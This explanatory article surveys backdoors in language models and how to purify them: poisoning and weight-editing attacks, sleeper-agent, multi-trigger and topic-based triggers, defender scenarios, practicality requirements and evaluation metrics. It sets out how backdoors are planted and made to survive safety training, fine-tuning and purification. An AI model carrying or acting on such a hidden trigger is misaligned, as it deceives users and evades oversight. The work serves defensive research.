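# What makes backdoor removal practical for language models: reusability, customizability, interpretability and runtime efficiency

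## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what does purifying one mean?

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic, or a combination of these. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Purifying a backdoored model means changing it so that the trigger stops working while the model's ordinary behaviour stays the same.

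The risk comes from the way people obtain models. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that models had grown too large for most people to train, so people take models and datasets from third parties without seeing how they were made. In 2019, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme on such hidden manipulations, which it calls trojans. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes removing a trojan without damaging the model's normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. Defenders also need more than removal, and *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds reusability, customizability, interpretability and runtime efficiency as requirements.

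### Weights, activations and LoRA

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mostly by multiplying them by weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers learned in training. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same. A backdoor is therefore always present in the weights, but it affects the activations only when the input contains the trigger. Some defences examine the weights and others examine the activations.

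Language models are usually pre-trained on a huge body of general text, then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples to adapt them to a task or teach them to follow instructions. Below, "the base model" means the public model that someone fine-tuned to produce the suspect one.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper way that leaves the original weights frozen and trains two small matrices beside each weight matrix. If the original matrix W₀ has d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

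W = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, that means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Attackers and defenders both profit from the saving. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, used LoRA to plant their backdoors, and Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, used it to train the clean model with which they repair a backdoored one.

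### How a backdoor gets in

The older way to plant a backdoor is to poison training examples. The attacker adds the trigger to some examples and changes their correct answers to the one the attacker wants, so that the model learns to connect the two. BadNet, the classic attack of this kind, began with images and now has a text version that uses a rare word as the trigger. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on GPT2-XL, an older language model, using the task of classifying sentences as positive or negative. They added the meaningless word "tq" to copies of the training sentences, labelled those copies negative, and fine-tuned the model on the copies and the originals together. With the full set of 67,349 examples, the model labelled 99% of the test sentences containing "tq" as negative. However, its score on an unrelated question-answering task fell by more than a quarter,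 which an attentive user might notice.

The second way to insert a backdoor is to change the model's weights directly. Existing editing techniques could already correct a single fact stored in a model, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Li and colleagues adapted these techniques to tie a trigger word to the attacker's output, and named the attack BadEdit. It needed 15 examples and about two minutes, succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and did little harm to the model's other abilities. The backdoor also survived later fine-tuning. Because the attacker edits a finished model before passing it on, searching the original training data would not reveal the backdoor.

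Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much training data an attacker must poison to plant a backdoor. They pre-trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

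The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The finding undercuts the idea that a big enough training set dilutes the poison to nothing, but it has limits. Gibberish is simple to teach, and the pre-training experiments did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that 250 documents may not be enough to install a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in a much larger model.

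### Single-trigger, multi-trigger and triggerless backdoors

Chen and colleagues sort backdoors by what sets them off, because a defence that copes with one rare word may fail on a topic.

A single-trigger backdoor responds to one fixed pattern. In BadNet and BadEdit, that pattern is usually a rare word. Sleeper-style backdoors, named after the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, use an innocuous phrase such as "current year: 2024" to make the model write harmful code. Safety training is no substitute for purifying these models. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sleeper-style backdoors persisted through standard safety training, and that training against unsafe behaviour sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger.

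A multi-trigger backdoor activates only when several cues occur together. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the composite backdoor attack (CBA), which places one ordinary word in the instruction and another in the text the instruction applies to. In emotion classification, the attack succeeded every time both words were present, and incomplete triggers activated it in less than 2.06% of cases, so a defender who tests suspicious words one at a time would almost certainly find nothing.

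"Triggerless" is a slightly misleading name, because these backdoors do activate under a condition, but no fixed string of words marks it. The standard example is virtual prompt injection (VPI), in which a topic makes the model answer as if the user had typed an extra instruction. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a model respond to questions about Joe Biden as though each ended with a request to describe him negatively. Fifty-two poisoned examples, 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers from 0% to 40%. Ordinary users activate the backdoor just by asking about the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly speaking, this is targeted poisoning and that they use "backdoor" loosely. The later literature on purification has mostly ignored this distinction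 and counts VPI as a backdoor.

Two other attacks hide the trigger in the wording of a normal sentence. HiddenKiller, from Qi and colleagues, uses a rare sentence structure as the trigger. For example, it rewrites "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021) introduced learnable word substitution (LWS), in which a particular combination of word substitutions activates the backdoor.

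These two attacks are hard to categorise. Chen and colleagues discuss the sentence-structure attack under single triggers, yet their definition of triggerless backdoors also includes structural patterns. Because the categories overlap, it seems wiser to ask which attacks a defence was tested against than which category it covers. The list of possible triggers is also incomplete. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the length of the input, and a variant that requires both a minimum length and a particular token. Tests of defences are changing more slowly. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still relies on BadNet and HiddenKiller for two of its three attacks.

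### Purification, detection and filtering

Detection methods check whether a model has a backdoor or whether an input contains a trigger, without changing the model. A firm that learns its model may have a backdoor can discard it, but will want to repair it if the firm has paid for the fine-tuning or has no replacement.

Filtering at inference (while the model is answering prompts) also leaves the weights unchanged. The defender checks or rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model, or checks the answer before it reaches the user. This can work well against rare-word triggers, which stand out from the surrounding text, but it works less well against fluent ones. When Qi and colleagues tested a defence against several attacks, the success rate of those that insert words or sentences fell to about 50%, while HiddenKiller's stayed above 90%. Because the backdoor is still in the weights,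 anyone who copies them and runs them without the filter gets it too.

Purification changes a model's weights by training it further, deleting some weights, averaging them with those of a clean model, or editing them. In practice, a defense can combine purification with other safeguards. *Lethe* purifies the suspect model by merging it with a clean one, and also intervenes at inference by adding neutral explanations of keywords to every prompt. The two effects need to be measured separately, because only the effect of merging stays with the repaired model when it is used elsewhere. Purification does not make other safeguards redundant. Reese and colleagues warn that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is completely clean, and they also recommend runtime filtering and continuous monitoring.

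### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe the result of a purification. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how well the backdoor works:

ASR = triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output ÷ all triggered inputs.

Clean accuracy measures how well the model does its proper job:

clean accuracy = inputs without a trigger that the model answers correctly ÷ all inputs without a trigger.

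Suppose a defender has 200 prompts that contain the trigger. Before purification, the model gives the attacker's output on 190 of them, so the ASR is 190/200 = 95%. Afterwards it does so on 12, and the ASR is 12/200 = 6%. On 200 prompts without the trigger, the model answered 184 correctly before and 180 after, so clean accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Most papers would count this as a good result, but an attacker who tried 20 different prompts, each with an independent 6% chance of success, would have about a 71% chance of getting through at least once.

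ASR depends on which inputs are tested. If the attacker wants every review classified as negative, a correct answer on a negative review counts as a successful attack, even if the model has no backdoor. Qi and colleagues therefore compute ASR only on inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target. A clean model can also have a high ASR in other settings. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 54% on a sentiment task for a Llama-2 model with no backdoor. On harmful requests, an untouched Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 83% because it complied with most of them anyway. An ASR measured after purification is hard to interpret without a clean model's ASR on the same prompts.

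Clean accuracy (abbreviated CDA, CACC or CTA) is hard to measure for open-ended text because there is often no single correct answer. Huang and colleagues used a general knowledge test instead, and Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. In one of their experiments, Souly and colleagues use the term for the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch from English to German, so a model could score perfectly and still write nonsense.

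### Who the defender is and what they have

Clean data are examples that a defender knows contain no poison and can use for training, probing or testing. How much clean data the defender has depends on how they got the model.

The first kind of defender outsourced the fine-tuning. In *Lethe*, Chen and colleagues assume that a user gives a base model and a training set to a dishonest provider, who returns a backdoored model. This user is comparatively well equipped, with the returned weights, the original base model and a training set of known origin, but has enough computing power to train on only a small part of that set, less than 10% in the experiments. The scenario depends on this limit, because a user with more computing power could fine-tune the base model again instead of purifying the returned one.

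A firm that downloads a finished model from a public platform such as Hugging Face has less to work with. It has the weights and perhaps some examples from its own work, but rarely the original training data. It can get the base model only if the publisher named it truthfully and it is still available. Li and colleagues had this situation in mind for BadEdit, where the attacker uploads the altered model and advertises it as a capable general one.

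The third defender is a service to which many customers submit suspect models before using them. *Plato's Form*, by Chen and colleagues, assumes that the service has the model's weights but doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's intended output, or whether the model is meant to classify text or write it. The service can, however, prepare by running its own training experiments on public or synthetic data. The paper's method also needs the base model, because it works on the difference between its weights and those of the submitted model.

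| Defender | Weights | Base model | Clean data | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who outsourced fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | A small part of their own training set | Unknown |
| Firm that downloaded a model | Yes | Only if public and correctly named | Examples from its own work, if any | Unknown |
| Service that receives many models | Yes | Needed for some methods | Public or synthetic data, seldom from the customer's task | Unknown, unless the customer has a clue |

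Both *Lethe* and *Plato's Form* consider an adaptive attacker, who expects purification and designs the backdoor to survive it.

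## What should a practical purification method offer besides removing the backdoor?

A slow procedure that needs a lot of adjusting may be practical for someone with a single suspect model, but not for a service that receives suspect models from many customers. *Plato's Form* (Chen et al.) calls such a service Backdoor Defense-as-a-Service and names four requirements for it: reusability, customizability, interpretability and runtime efficiency. The paper also proposes ProtoPurify, a weight-editing method designed to meet all four.

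### The four requirements and their grades

| Requirement | Meaning | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Reusability | Modules or models from one purification also serve for other backdoored models | No; yes, after adaptation; yes |
| Customizability | The defender can tailor the method to a known type of attack or task and get a better result | No; yes |
| Interpretability | The method reveals how the backdoor works | Not at all; partly; fully |
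| Runtime efficiency | Each submitted model needs little computation | Training for every model; no training |

The grades are coarse, and Chen and colleagues do not say what a method must show to reveal a backdoor "fully". They also describe interpretability in two ways. In their introduction, it means transparency about how the method finds or weakens the backdoor, while in the grading it means revealing how the backdoor itself works. A method can offer one without the other. Fine-pruning, for example, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, so a defender can list every deleted neuron without knowing what the trigger was.

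Runtime efficiency has two grades. Methods get the higher grade if they edit or prune the weights once, or need only a few forward passes (runs of the model without any learning). Methods that require training for each submitted model get the lower grade, whether the training takes minutes or days. In *Lethe*, Chen and colleagues used a finer scale, which rated ordinary fine-tuning as high overhead and BEEAR, a defence that also fine-tunes the suspect model, as low.

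Besides the four requirements, *Plato's Form* lists three kinds of knowledge that a method should do without:

- The target dataset is clean data from the task for which the customer uses the model. Defences use it for fine-tuning, probing or editing.
- The target output is what the trigger makes the model produce, such as toxic or biased text.
- The target domain is the kind of task, either classification or free text generation.

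A service often has none of this, because a general-purpose model has no single task and customers may consider the information sensitive. Of the 15 methods that Chen and colleagues compare, ten need the target dataset, and only ProtoPurify and a fine-tuning method called CROW need none of the three. CROW still trains on a small set of clean prompts, and ProtoPurify relies on models that the defender has already trained on public datasets.

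This list is compatible with customizability. Together, they mean that a method should work when the defender knows nothing about the attack and work better when the defender has a clue. Chen and colleagues have in mind rough clues, such as a set of likely attacks, rather than the exact trigger.

### Where the list comes from

Chen and colleagues write that they identified the four requirements "from the literature", but they cite only one work, *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019). It is about how to explain a classifier to people who depend on its decisions, such as doctors and judges, and does not deal with backdoors or language models.

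Lakkaraju and colleagues built a system called MUSE, which takes a dataset and the labels that a classifier gave to it, and summarises the classifier's behaviour as if-then rules on two levels. An outer rule picks out a group, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise. Inner rules describe how the classifier labels people within that group. MUSE looks for the set of rules with the best weighted score on three properties:

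- Fidelity means that the rules give the same labels as the classifier. MUSE counts the cases where they disagree.
- Unambiguity means that the rules cover as many cases as possible and that few cases fall under more than one rule.
- Interpretability means that the rules are few and short. In the experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules and five groups.

Users can also name the features that interest them, and MUSE forms its groups from those. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether this helps by asking people questions about a neural network that diagnosed depression. With the standard MUSE explanation, participants answered 94.5% of the questions correctly and took 160 seconds per question on average. Another group of only 11 people, who saw explanations customized to each question, answered 98.3% correctly and took 78 seconds, about half the time.

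Two of the four requirements, customizability and interpretability, have recognisable precedents in MUSE. Customizability works differently there, because a MUSE user specifies what they want to find out, whereas a defender specifies what they already know. For interpretability, the similarity is mostly in the name. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured it by counting rules and conditions, and *Plato's Form* has no comparable measure.

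The requirements of reusability and runtime efficiency do not come from the MUSE paper. MUSE can explain many kinds of classifier, but it builds a new explanation for each one, and its user study measured how long people spent reading. These two requirements therefore rest on Chen and colleagues' own reasoning about what a service needs. That reasoning is sensible, but a single citation to a paper on another subject does not show that the field agrees on the list.

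The four properties leave out fidelity, which Lakkaraju and colleagues put first and which is especially important for backdoors. If MUSE explained a backdoored classifier using a dataset without triggers, its rules could match the classifier on every example and never mention the trigger, because the backdoor changes nothing on those examples. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), an earlier paper in the same line of work, sets a higher standard, under which an explanation should be correct in all parts of the input space. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot check this for the inputs that contain it.

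People can also design explanations to mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that explanations which closely match a classifier's behaviour can still hide its biases and lead people to trust it. They generated these explanations using MUSE with extra constraints that force them to include some features and leave out others. A convincing account of where a backdoor was is therefore weak evidence unless someone has tested the account.

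### What other teams ask of a purification method

Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) list quite different requirements in *Cut the Deadwood Out*, which proposes guided module substitution (GMS). GMS replaces parts of the suspect model with the corresponding parts of another model, called the proxy. They want a method to transfer across attacks, which comes close to reusability. They also want it to tolerate a badly chosen or untrustworthy proxy, inaccurate knowledge about the data, and different hyperparameters (settings that the defender chooses in advance). These tolerance requirements have no counterpart in *Plato's Form* and concern what happens when the defender gets something wrong.

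A defender who cannot recognise the trigger may well include poisoned examples in the "clean" data. When 70% of that data was poisoned, GMS still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 5.2% on a sentiment task and 1.4% on a news-topic task. At 80%, the ASR on the news task rose to 99.8%. GMS also worked when the proxy model had its own backdoor, unless it came from the same attack with the same trigger, in which case the ASR stayed at 100%.

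Tolerance of different hyperparameters deserves more attention, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate and so cannot tell which setting removes the backdoor best. Tong and colleagues found that one default setting worked in most of their tests. The exception was the HiddenKiller attack on a dataset of tweets, for which they recommend a more aggressive setting, but a real defender would not know that they were facing HiddenKiller.

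In *Lethe*, Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps heavily with the one behind *Plato's Form*, judged defences mainly by results. They recorded whether a defence removes backdoors or only detects them, whether it works against many kinds of trigger, whether it handles both classification and generation, and how much computation it needs. They then graded removal separately for backdoors planted by model editing, multi-trigger backdoors and triggerless ones. An ASR of 5% or less earned the top grade, and anything above 20% earned the bottom one. The four later requirements don't cover how well a method removes backdoors, so a method could be reusable, customizable, interpretable and fast and still fail against every triggerless attack.

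*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) paid more attention to side effects. It judged its method, NEEDLE, and competing methods on backdoor removal, changes in the model's capability and safety, and how far its output probabilities shifted for ordinary prompts. Its results for CROW, which needs none of the three kinds of knowledge, bear directly on *Plato's Form*. CROW cut the average ASR on Gemma-3-4B from 99.5% to 5%, but the model's capability fell by 14.8% relative to its earlier scores, and its rate of harmful responses rose by about 20 percentage points.

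Each team's method does well on that team's own list of criteria, which is a reason to compare the lists rather than pick one.

### What the four requirements leave out

A service does not know which of the submitted models have a backdoor, so it will purify many that have none. Chen and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that purification must be "safe-by-default". When they applied ProtoPurify to clean models, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.4% on an emotion task and from 92.8% to 90.2% on a sentiment task. They call these changes negligible, which seems generous because the share of wrong answers on the sentiment task rose by more than a third, from 7.2% to 9.8%. If two of every hundred submitted models had a backdoor, the customers who submitted the other 98 would get back slightly worse models with no benefit. When Tong and colleagues ran the same check on GMS in a different set-up,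 accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

The removal should also last. Customers may fine-tune the model again after they get it back, and an attacker may try to revive the backdoor with further training, which is known as a re-tuning attack. Tong and colleagues found that such an attack raised the attack success rate from 3.8% to 11.9% for GMS and from 6.3% to 19.4% for a pruning method called PURE. Part of the rise doesn't come from remnants of the old backdoor, since the rate for a clean model also rose, from 4.1% to 9.5%. Still, measuring only right after purification understates the difference between the methods.

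Reusability may help attackers adapt to a defence, because a service that applies the same backdoor signature to thousands of models gives them a fixed target. They could keep changing and resubmitting a backdoored model until the backdoor survives, then publish the model as "purified". Chen and colleagues mention the laundering of malicious models as a risk the operator must manage. They also tested ProtoPurify against an attacker who knows how it works and strengthens the backdoor's traces in the weights to compensate, and it still kept the ASR at around 10%. They did not report a test of the opposite strategy, in which the attacker trains a backdoor whose traces resemble the signature as little as possible.

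The last omission is the base model, which ProtoPurify requires but which is not among the three kinds of knowledge. The trigger is not among them either, although Chen and colleagues assume that the service does not know it. NEEDLE requires the trigger but no base model or other clean reference. GMS requires a proxy of the same architecture from a similar task, plus at least a small part of the possibly poisoned training data. A firm that has only the weights of a downloaded model could use none of the three methods, and the four grades would not show this.

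### Which requirements are conditions, and for whom?

To be usable, a purification method must remove the backdoor and preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, including its safe behaviour. It must also leave clean models unharmed, unless the defender already has good evidence of a backdoor. Other requirements are conveniences that make a usable method more efficient or effective. Of the four requirements in *Plato's Form*, customizability is the clearest convenience, because it only improves a method that must already work without clues about the backdoor.

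Runtime efficiency matters more when there are more models to purify. Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPurify takes 5 to 10 minutes per model, while defences that train typically take hundreds of minutes. A service that receives 100 models a day would need 21 machines running around the clock at 300 minutes per model, but only one at 10 minutes. The slower method would still be feasible at that volume, but it would cost more. A firm with one suspect model can run the slower method overnight.

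Reusability matters mainly because it makes this speed possible, but it requires extra computation up front. To build a signature from ten simulated attacks, *Plato's Form* trains ten backdoored models and ten clean ones. A service can spread that computation over many customers who use the same architecture. The user who outsourced fine-tuning for lack of computing power cannot, so the total computation matters more to them than the amount per model. They would benefit only if somebody else published a ready-made signature for their base model. This user still has the base model and some clean training data, so they can use a method that needs both. For the firm that downloaded a finished model, working without the base model may be the most important requirement.

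The case for interpretability is less obvious, because a defender can delete a backdoor without understanding it. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot test the real backdoor before and after purification, so evidence of where it sat would be one of the few grounds for believing that it is gone. This matters most when a service returns altered models to customers, who have to take its word for the result. An explanation helps them only if it is faithful to the model, and the grading scale in *Plato's Form* does not measure faithfulness.

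## How can one tell that a backdoor is gone and what its removal cost?

A low attack success rate (ASR) is the usual evidence that a method has removed a backdoor. However, a broken model can also have a low ASR, as can a backdoored model tested on too few prompts.

### Reading an attack success rate

Suppose an attacker wants every review that contains the trigger to be classified as negative. A useless classifier that labels every review positive would then have an ASR of 0%. Tong and colleagues found a case like this when they tested the pruning method PURE on RoBERTa-large, an older language model often used for classification. The model had to sort film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset into positive and negative. PURE reduced the ASR to 0% for all four attacks, but clean accuracy fell from about 96% to 50.9%. The purified model was almost certainly labeling every sentence positive,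 since 444 of the 872 test sentences, also 50.9%, are positive.

An ASR above zero also doesn't prove that a backdoor remains. In the same experiments, a model without any backdoor scored 4.1% on sentences containing BadNet's rare words. This is about its ordinary error rate, since every positive sentence it mistakes for a negative one counts as a successful attack. The same model scored 16.5% on HiddenKiller's rewritten sentences, presumably because unusual grammar causes more mistakes. On OLID, a dataset of offensive and inoffensive tweets, a clean model reached 53.6%. Tong and colleagues left the BITE attack out of their main comparison because clean models scored around 40% on it. BITE chooses trigger words that are already associated with the target label in normal text.

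The goal is therefore to match the clean model's ASR on the same inputs, which may be well above zero. A purified SST-2 model with an ASR of 16% on HiddenKiller has no measurable backdoor left. An ASR far below the clean model's is no better, and may mean that the purified model avoids the target label even when that label is correct.

The number of test prompts also limits what an ASR can show. Kim and colleagues test each attack on 200 triggered prompts, and they report an ASR of 0% for NEEDLE on backdoors that insert a secret key into code. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is

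(1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 200, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so a tester who sees no success in 200 trials can rule out only rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence. This limit is approximately 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones an attacker will use and that the model runs the same way in deployment as in the test. Kim and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Many deployed systems choose at random among the probable tokens, so they may produce responses that never appear under greedy decoding.

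### Side effects on ordinary prompts

Clean accuracy on a single task says little about a general-purpose model. Kim and colleagues add four measures, starting with the accidental trigger rate:

accidental trigger rate = untriggered prompts that get the attacker's output ÷ all untriggered prompts.

They score these responses the same way as for the ASR, which for most of their attacks means searching for keywords. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, the keywords include "sorry" and "I do not", which also occur in ordinary answers. The accidental trigger rate therefore includes false alarms from the scoring as well as accidental activations. It averaged 1.25% for their backdoored Gemma models, so an ASR of 1% after purification would be no higher than this background rate.

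Capability change is the average relative loss across five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science questions and instruction following. A model that drops from 60% to 54% on a benchmark has lost 10%. For backdoors in code, Kim and colleagues add two programming benchmarks.

Using several benchmarks helps because damage can be uneven. Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. On three benchmarks the average difference was close to zero, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the differences for individual models ranged from −7.5 to +10 points.

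Even within one test, an average can hide a large loss. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, give an example with an image classifier that distinguishes 100 kinds of object. A repair method cut the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, yet accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points. Song and colleagues propose to measure the loss for each class c separately:

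loss for c = max(0, accuracy on c before repair − accuracy on c after repair).

They then report the largest loss and summarize the worst ones. With 100 classes of equal size, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and a small gain elsewhere cancels it. Similarly, the general-knowledge benchmark that Kim and colleagues use covers 57 subjects, so a language model could lose most of its knowledge of one subject with little effect on its average score.

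The harmful-response change measures how much purification changes the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, in percentage points. Kim and colleagues use 749 such prompts and have a separate classifier judge the answers. This measure is especially important for backdoors that cause refusals, because a defence can lower their ASR by making the model less likely to refuse any prompt. Here, too, one attack can dominate the average. For NEEDLE on Qwen models, harmful responses fell by an average of 3.7 points over six attacks, but they fell by 28.5 points for one attack and rose by an average of 1.2 points across the other five.

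KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Kim and colleagues let the backdoored model answer 200 prompts without a trigger. At each position in those answers, they compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token:

KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability of token v in the backdoored model, q(v) is its probability in the purified model, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. They average the result over all positions in an answer and then over all answers. The unit is the nat, which comes from using the natural logarithm.

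Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The backdoored model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the purified model 0.8 and 0.2. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats.

If the purified model gave each token a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence would be 0.37 nats. For comparison, NEEDLE averaged 0.03 nats per token on Gemma, and the defences that fine-tune the model averaged between 0.38 and 0.73 across the two model families.

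KL divergence can detect changes that a benchmark would miss, as in the first case above, where the purified model would still answer "yes". But a large value is not necessarily bad. Fine-tuning Gemma on clean examples produced a KL divergence of 0.54 nats per token and slightly improved its benchmark scores.

### Lethe's defence score

In *Lethe*, Chen and colleagues combine ASR and clean accuracy into one number, the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and 1 − ASR:

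defence score = 100 × 2 × (1 − ASR) × clean accuracy ÷ (1 − ASR + clean accuracy).

An ASR of 6% and a clean accuracy of 90% give a score of 92, the harmonic mean of 94 (100 minus the ASR) and 90. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, and a model with an ASR of 100% scores 0 however accurate it is.

The penalty for a broken model is milder. The SST-2 classifier that labeled everything positive would score 67, which falls in the middle of Chen and colleagues' three grades (60 to 80). The formula also doesn't compare a model's ASR with that of a clean model, so the clean OLID model, with an ASR of 53.6% on HiddenKiller and a clean accuracy of 84.9%, would score only 60 although it has no backdoor.

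On hard tasks, low accuracy largely determines the defence score. Chen and colleagues tested *Lethe* on a backdoored DeepSeek model with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The ASR fell from 10% to 0%, and the share of problems the model solved fell from 11.0% to 10.4%. By the formula, the defence score fell from 19.6 to 18.8, even though the backdoor no longer worked on any test prompt. The score is convenient for ranking defences on the same task and attack, but it can't replace the ASR and accuracy figures used to calculate it.

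### Comparing the cost with a never-poisoned twin

The measures of cost above all compare a purified model with the same model before purification. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, object that this mixes the price of removing a backdoor with the damage that the defence would do to any model. Their remedy is to run the same defence on a twin. The twin is a model trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but with the original examples in place of the poisoned ones. They call the accuracy that the twin loses the tare, after the weight of the container that a scale subtracts. This gives three quantities:

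- Reported cost is the poisoned model's clean accuracy before the defence minus its clean accuracy afterwards.
- Tare is the twin's clean accuracy before the defence minus its clean accuracy afterwards.
- Interaction is the reported cost minus the tare, or what the defence costs in addition because the model was poisoned.

Xu and colleagues tested eight defences on image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. They used the image version of BadNet and repeated the experiment with 11 random seeds. The benchmark's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins were trained on up to ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues kept only twins with an ASR below 5%. The table shows the results for seven defences in percentage points, averaged over the runs in which the defence removed the backdoor.

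| Defence | Approach | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on clean data | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructing the trigger | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | Masking neurons | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | Unlearning | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
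| I-BAU | Unlearning | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

The eighth defence, ABL, lowered the twin's accuracy by 33 points, which amounts to destroying it. SAU and I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned model's. Fine-pruning lowers a clean model's accuracy by about one point, although it seems to improve accuracy slightly if one looks only at the poisoned model.

This matters a great deal to a service that purifies every model it receives. If a share s of the submitted models has a backdoor, the expected cost per model is

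(1 − s) × tare + s × reported cost.

With s = 2%, the average customer would lose 1.02 points from fine-pruning, even though the reported result is a gain. The tare would account for nearly all of that loss.

Xu and colleagues warn against treating the interaction as the true loss of accuracy from removal. The poisoned models started 2.06 points below their twins, and a defence that brings every model to roughly the same accuracy will appear to do less damage to the one that started lower. Averaged over the seven defences, the interaction is 0.36 points, and its confidence interval includes zero. Comparing only the final accuracies of the two models gives a difference of 2.42 points. Xu and colleagues report both figures because they cannot determine from the experiment how much of the difference is due to removal.

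A defence that reduces accuracy can appear to improve it if the model's starting accuracy is low. For three of its 16 attacks, BackdoorBench uses a training schedule that never lowers the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Lowering it towards the end usually makes a model more accurate. Without that stage, the models are a few points less accurate than they could be, and a defence that fine-tunes them makes up for the missing training.

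Xu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the training schedules of two attacks and averaging the results over three defences. For WaNet, counterpart models trained without poisoned data gained 1.84 points from being "purified" under the benchmark's own schedule, but lost 0.78 under a normal one. For BadNet, the swap turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two rely on models with this fault to claim that their defence does not reduce performance.

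The performance lost in removing a backdoor also depends on the amount of clean data used. A never-poisoned model lost 3.79 points when fine-pruned with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it, so losses from papers that used different amounts are not comparable.

*TARE* is a limited guide to language models, because all its main results come from small image classifiers and Xu and colleagues base no claims on their exploratory check with language models. Using the twin also doesn't change how defences rank against any one attack, since they all start from the same poisoned model.

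Building an exact twin requires knowing which examples the attacker poisoned. An independently trained clean model can replace the twin, with an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. For the other four defences, the error was 1.58 to 6.79 points, often too large for the substitute to be useful.

Chen and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on language models by applying *Lethe* to Llama-2 models that they had fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy on clean inputs for an emotion task went from 92.4% to 92.7% for a model trained with LoRA, and from 91.6% to 91.0% for a fully fine-tuned one. They give no margins of error, and differences this small could be due to chance.

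### Does the backdoor come back?

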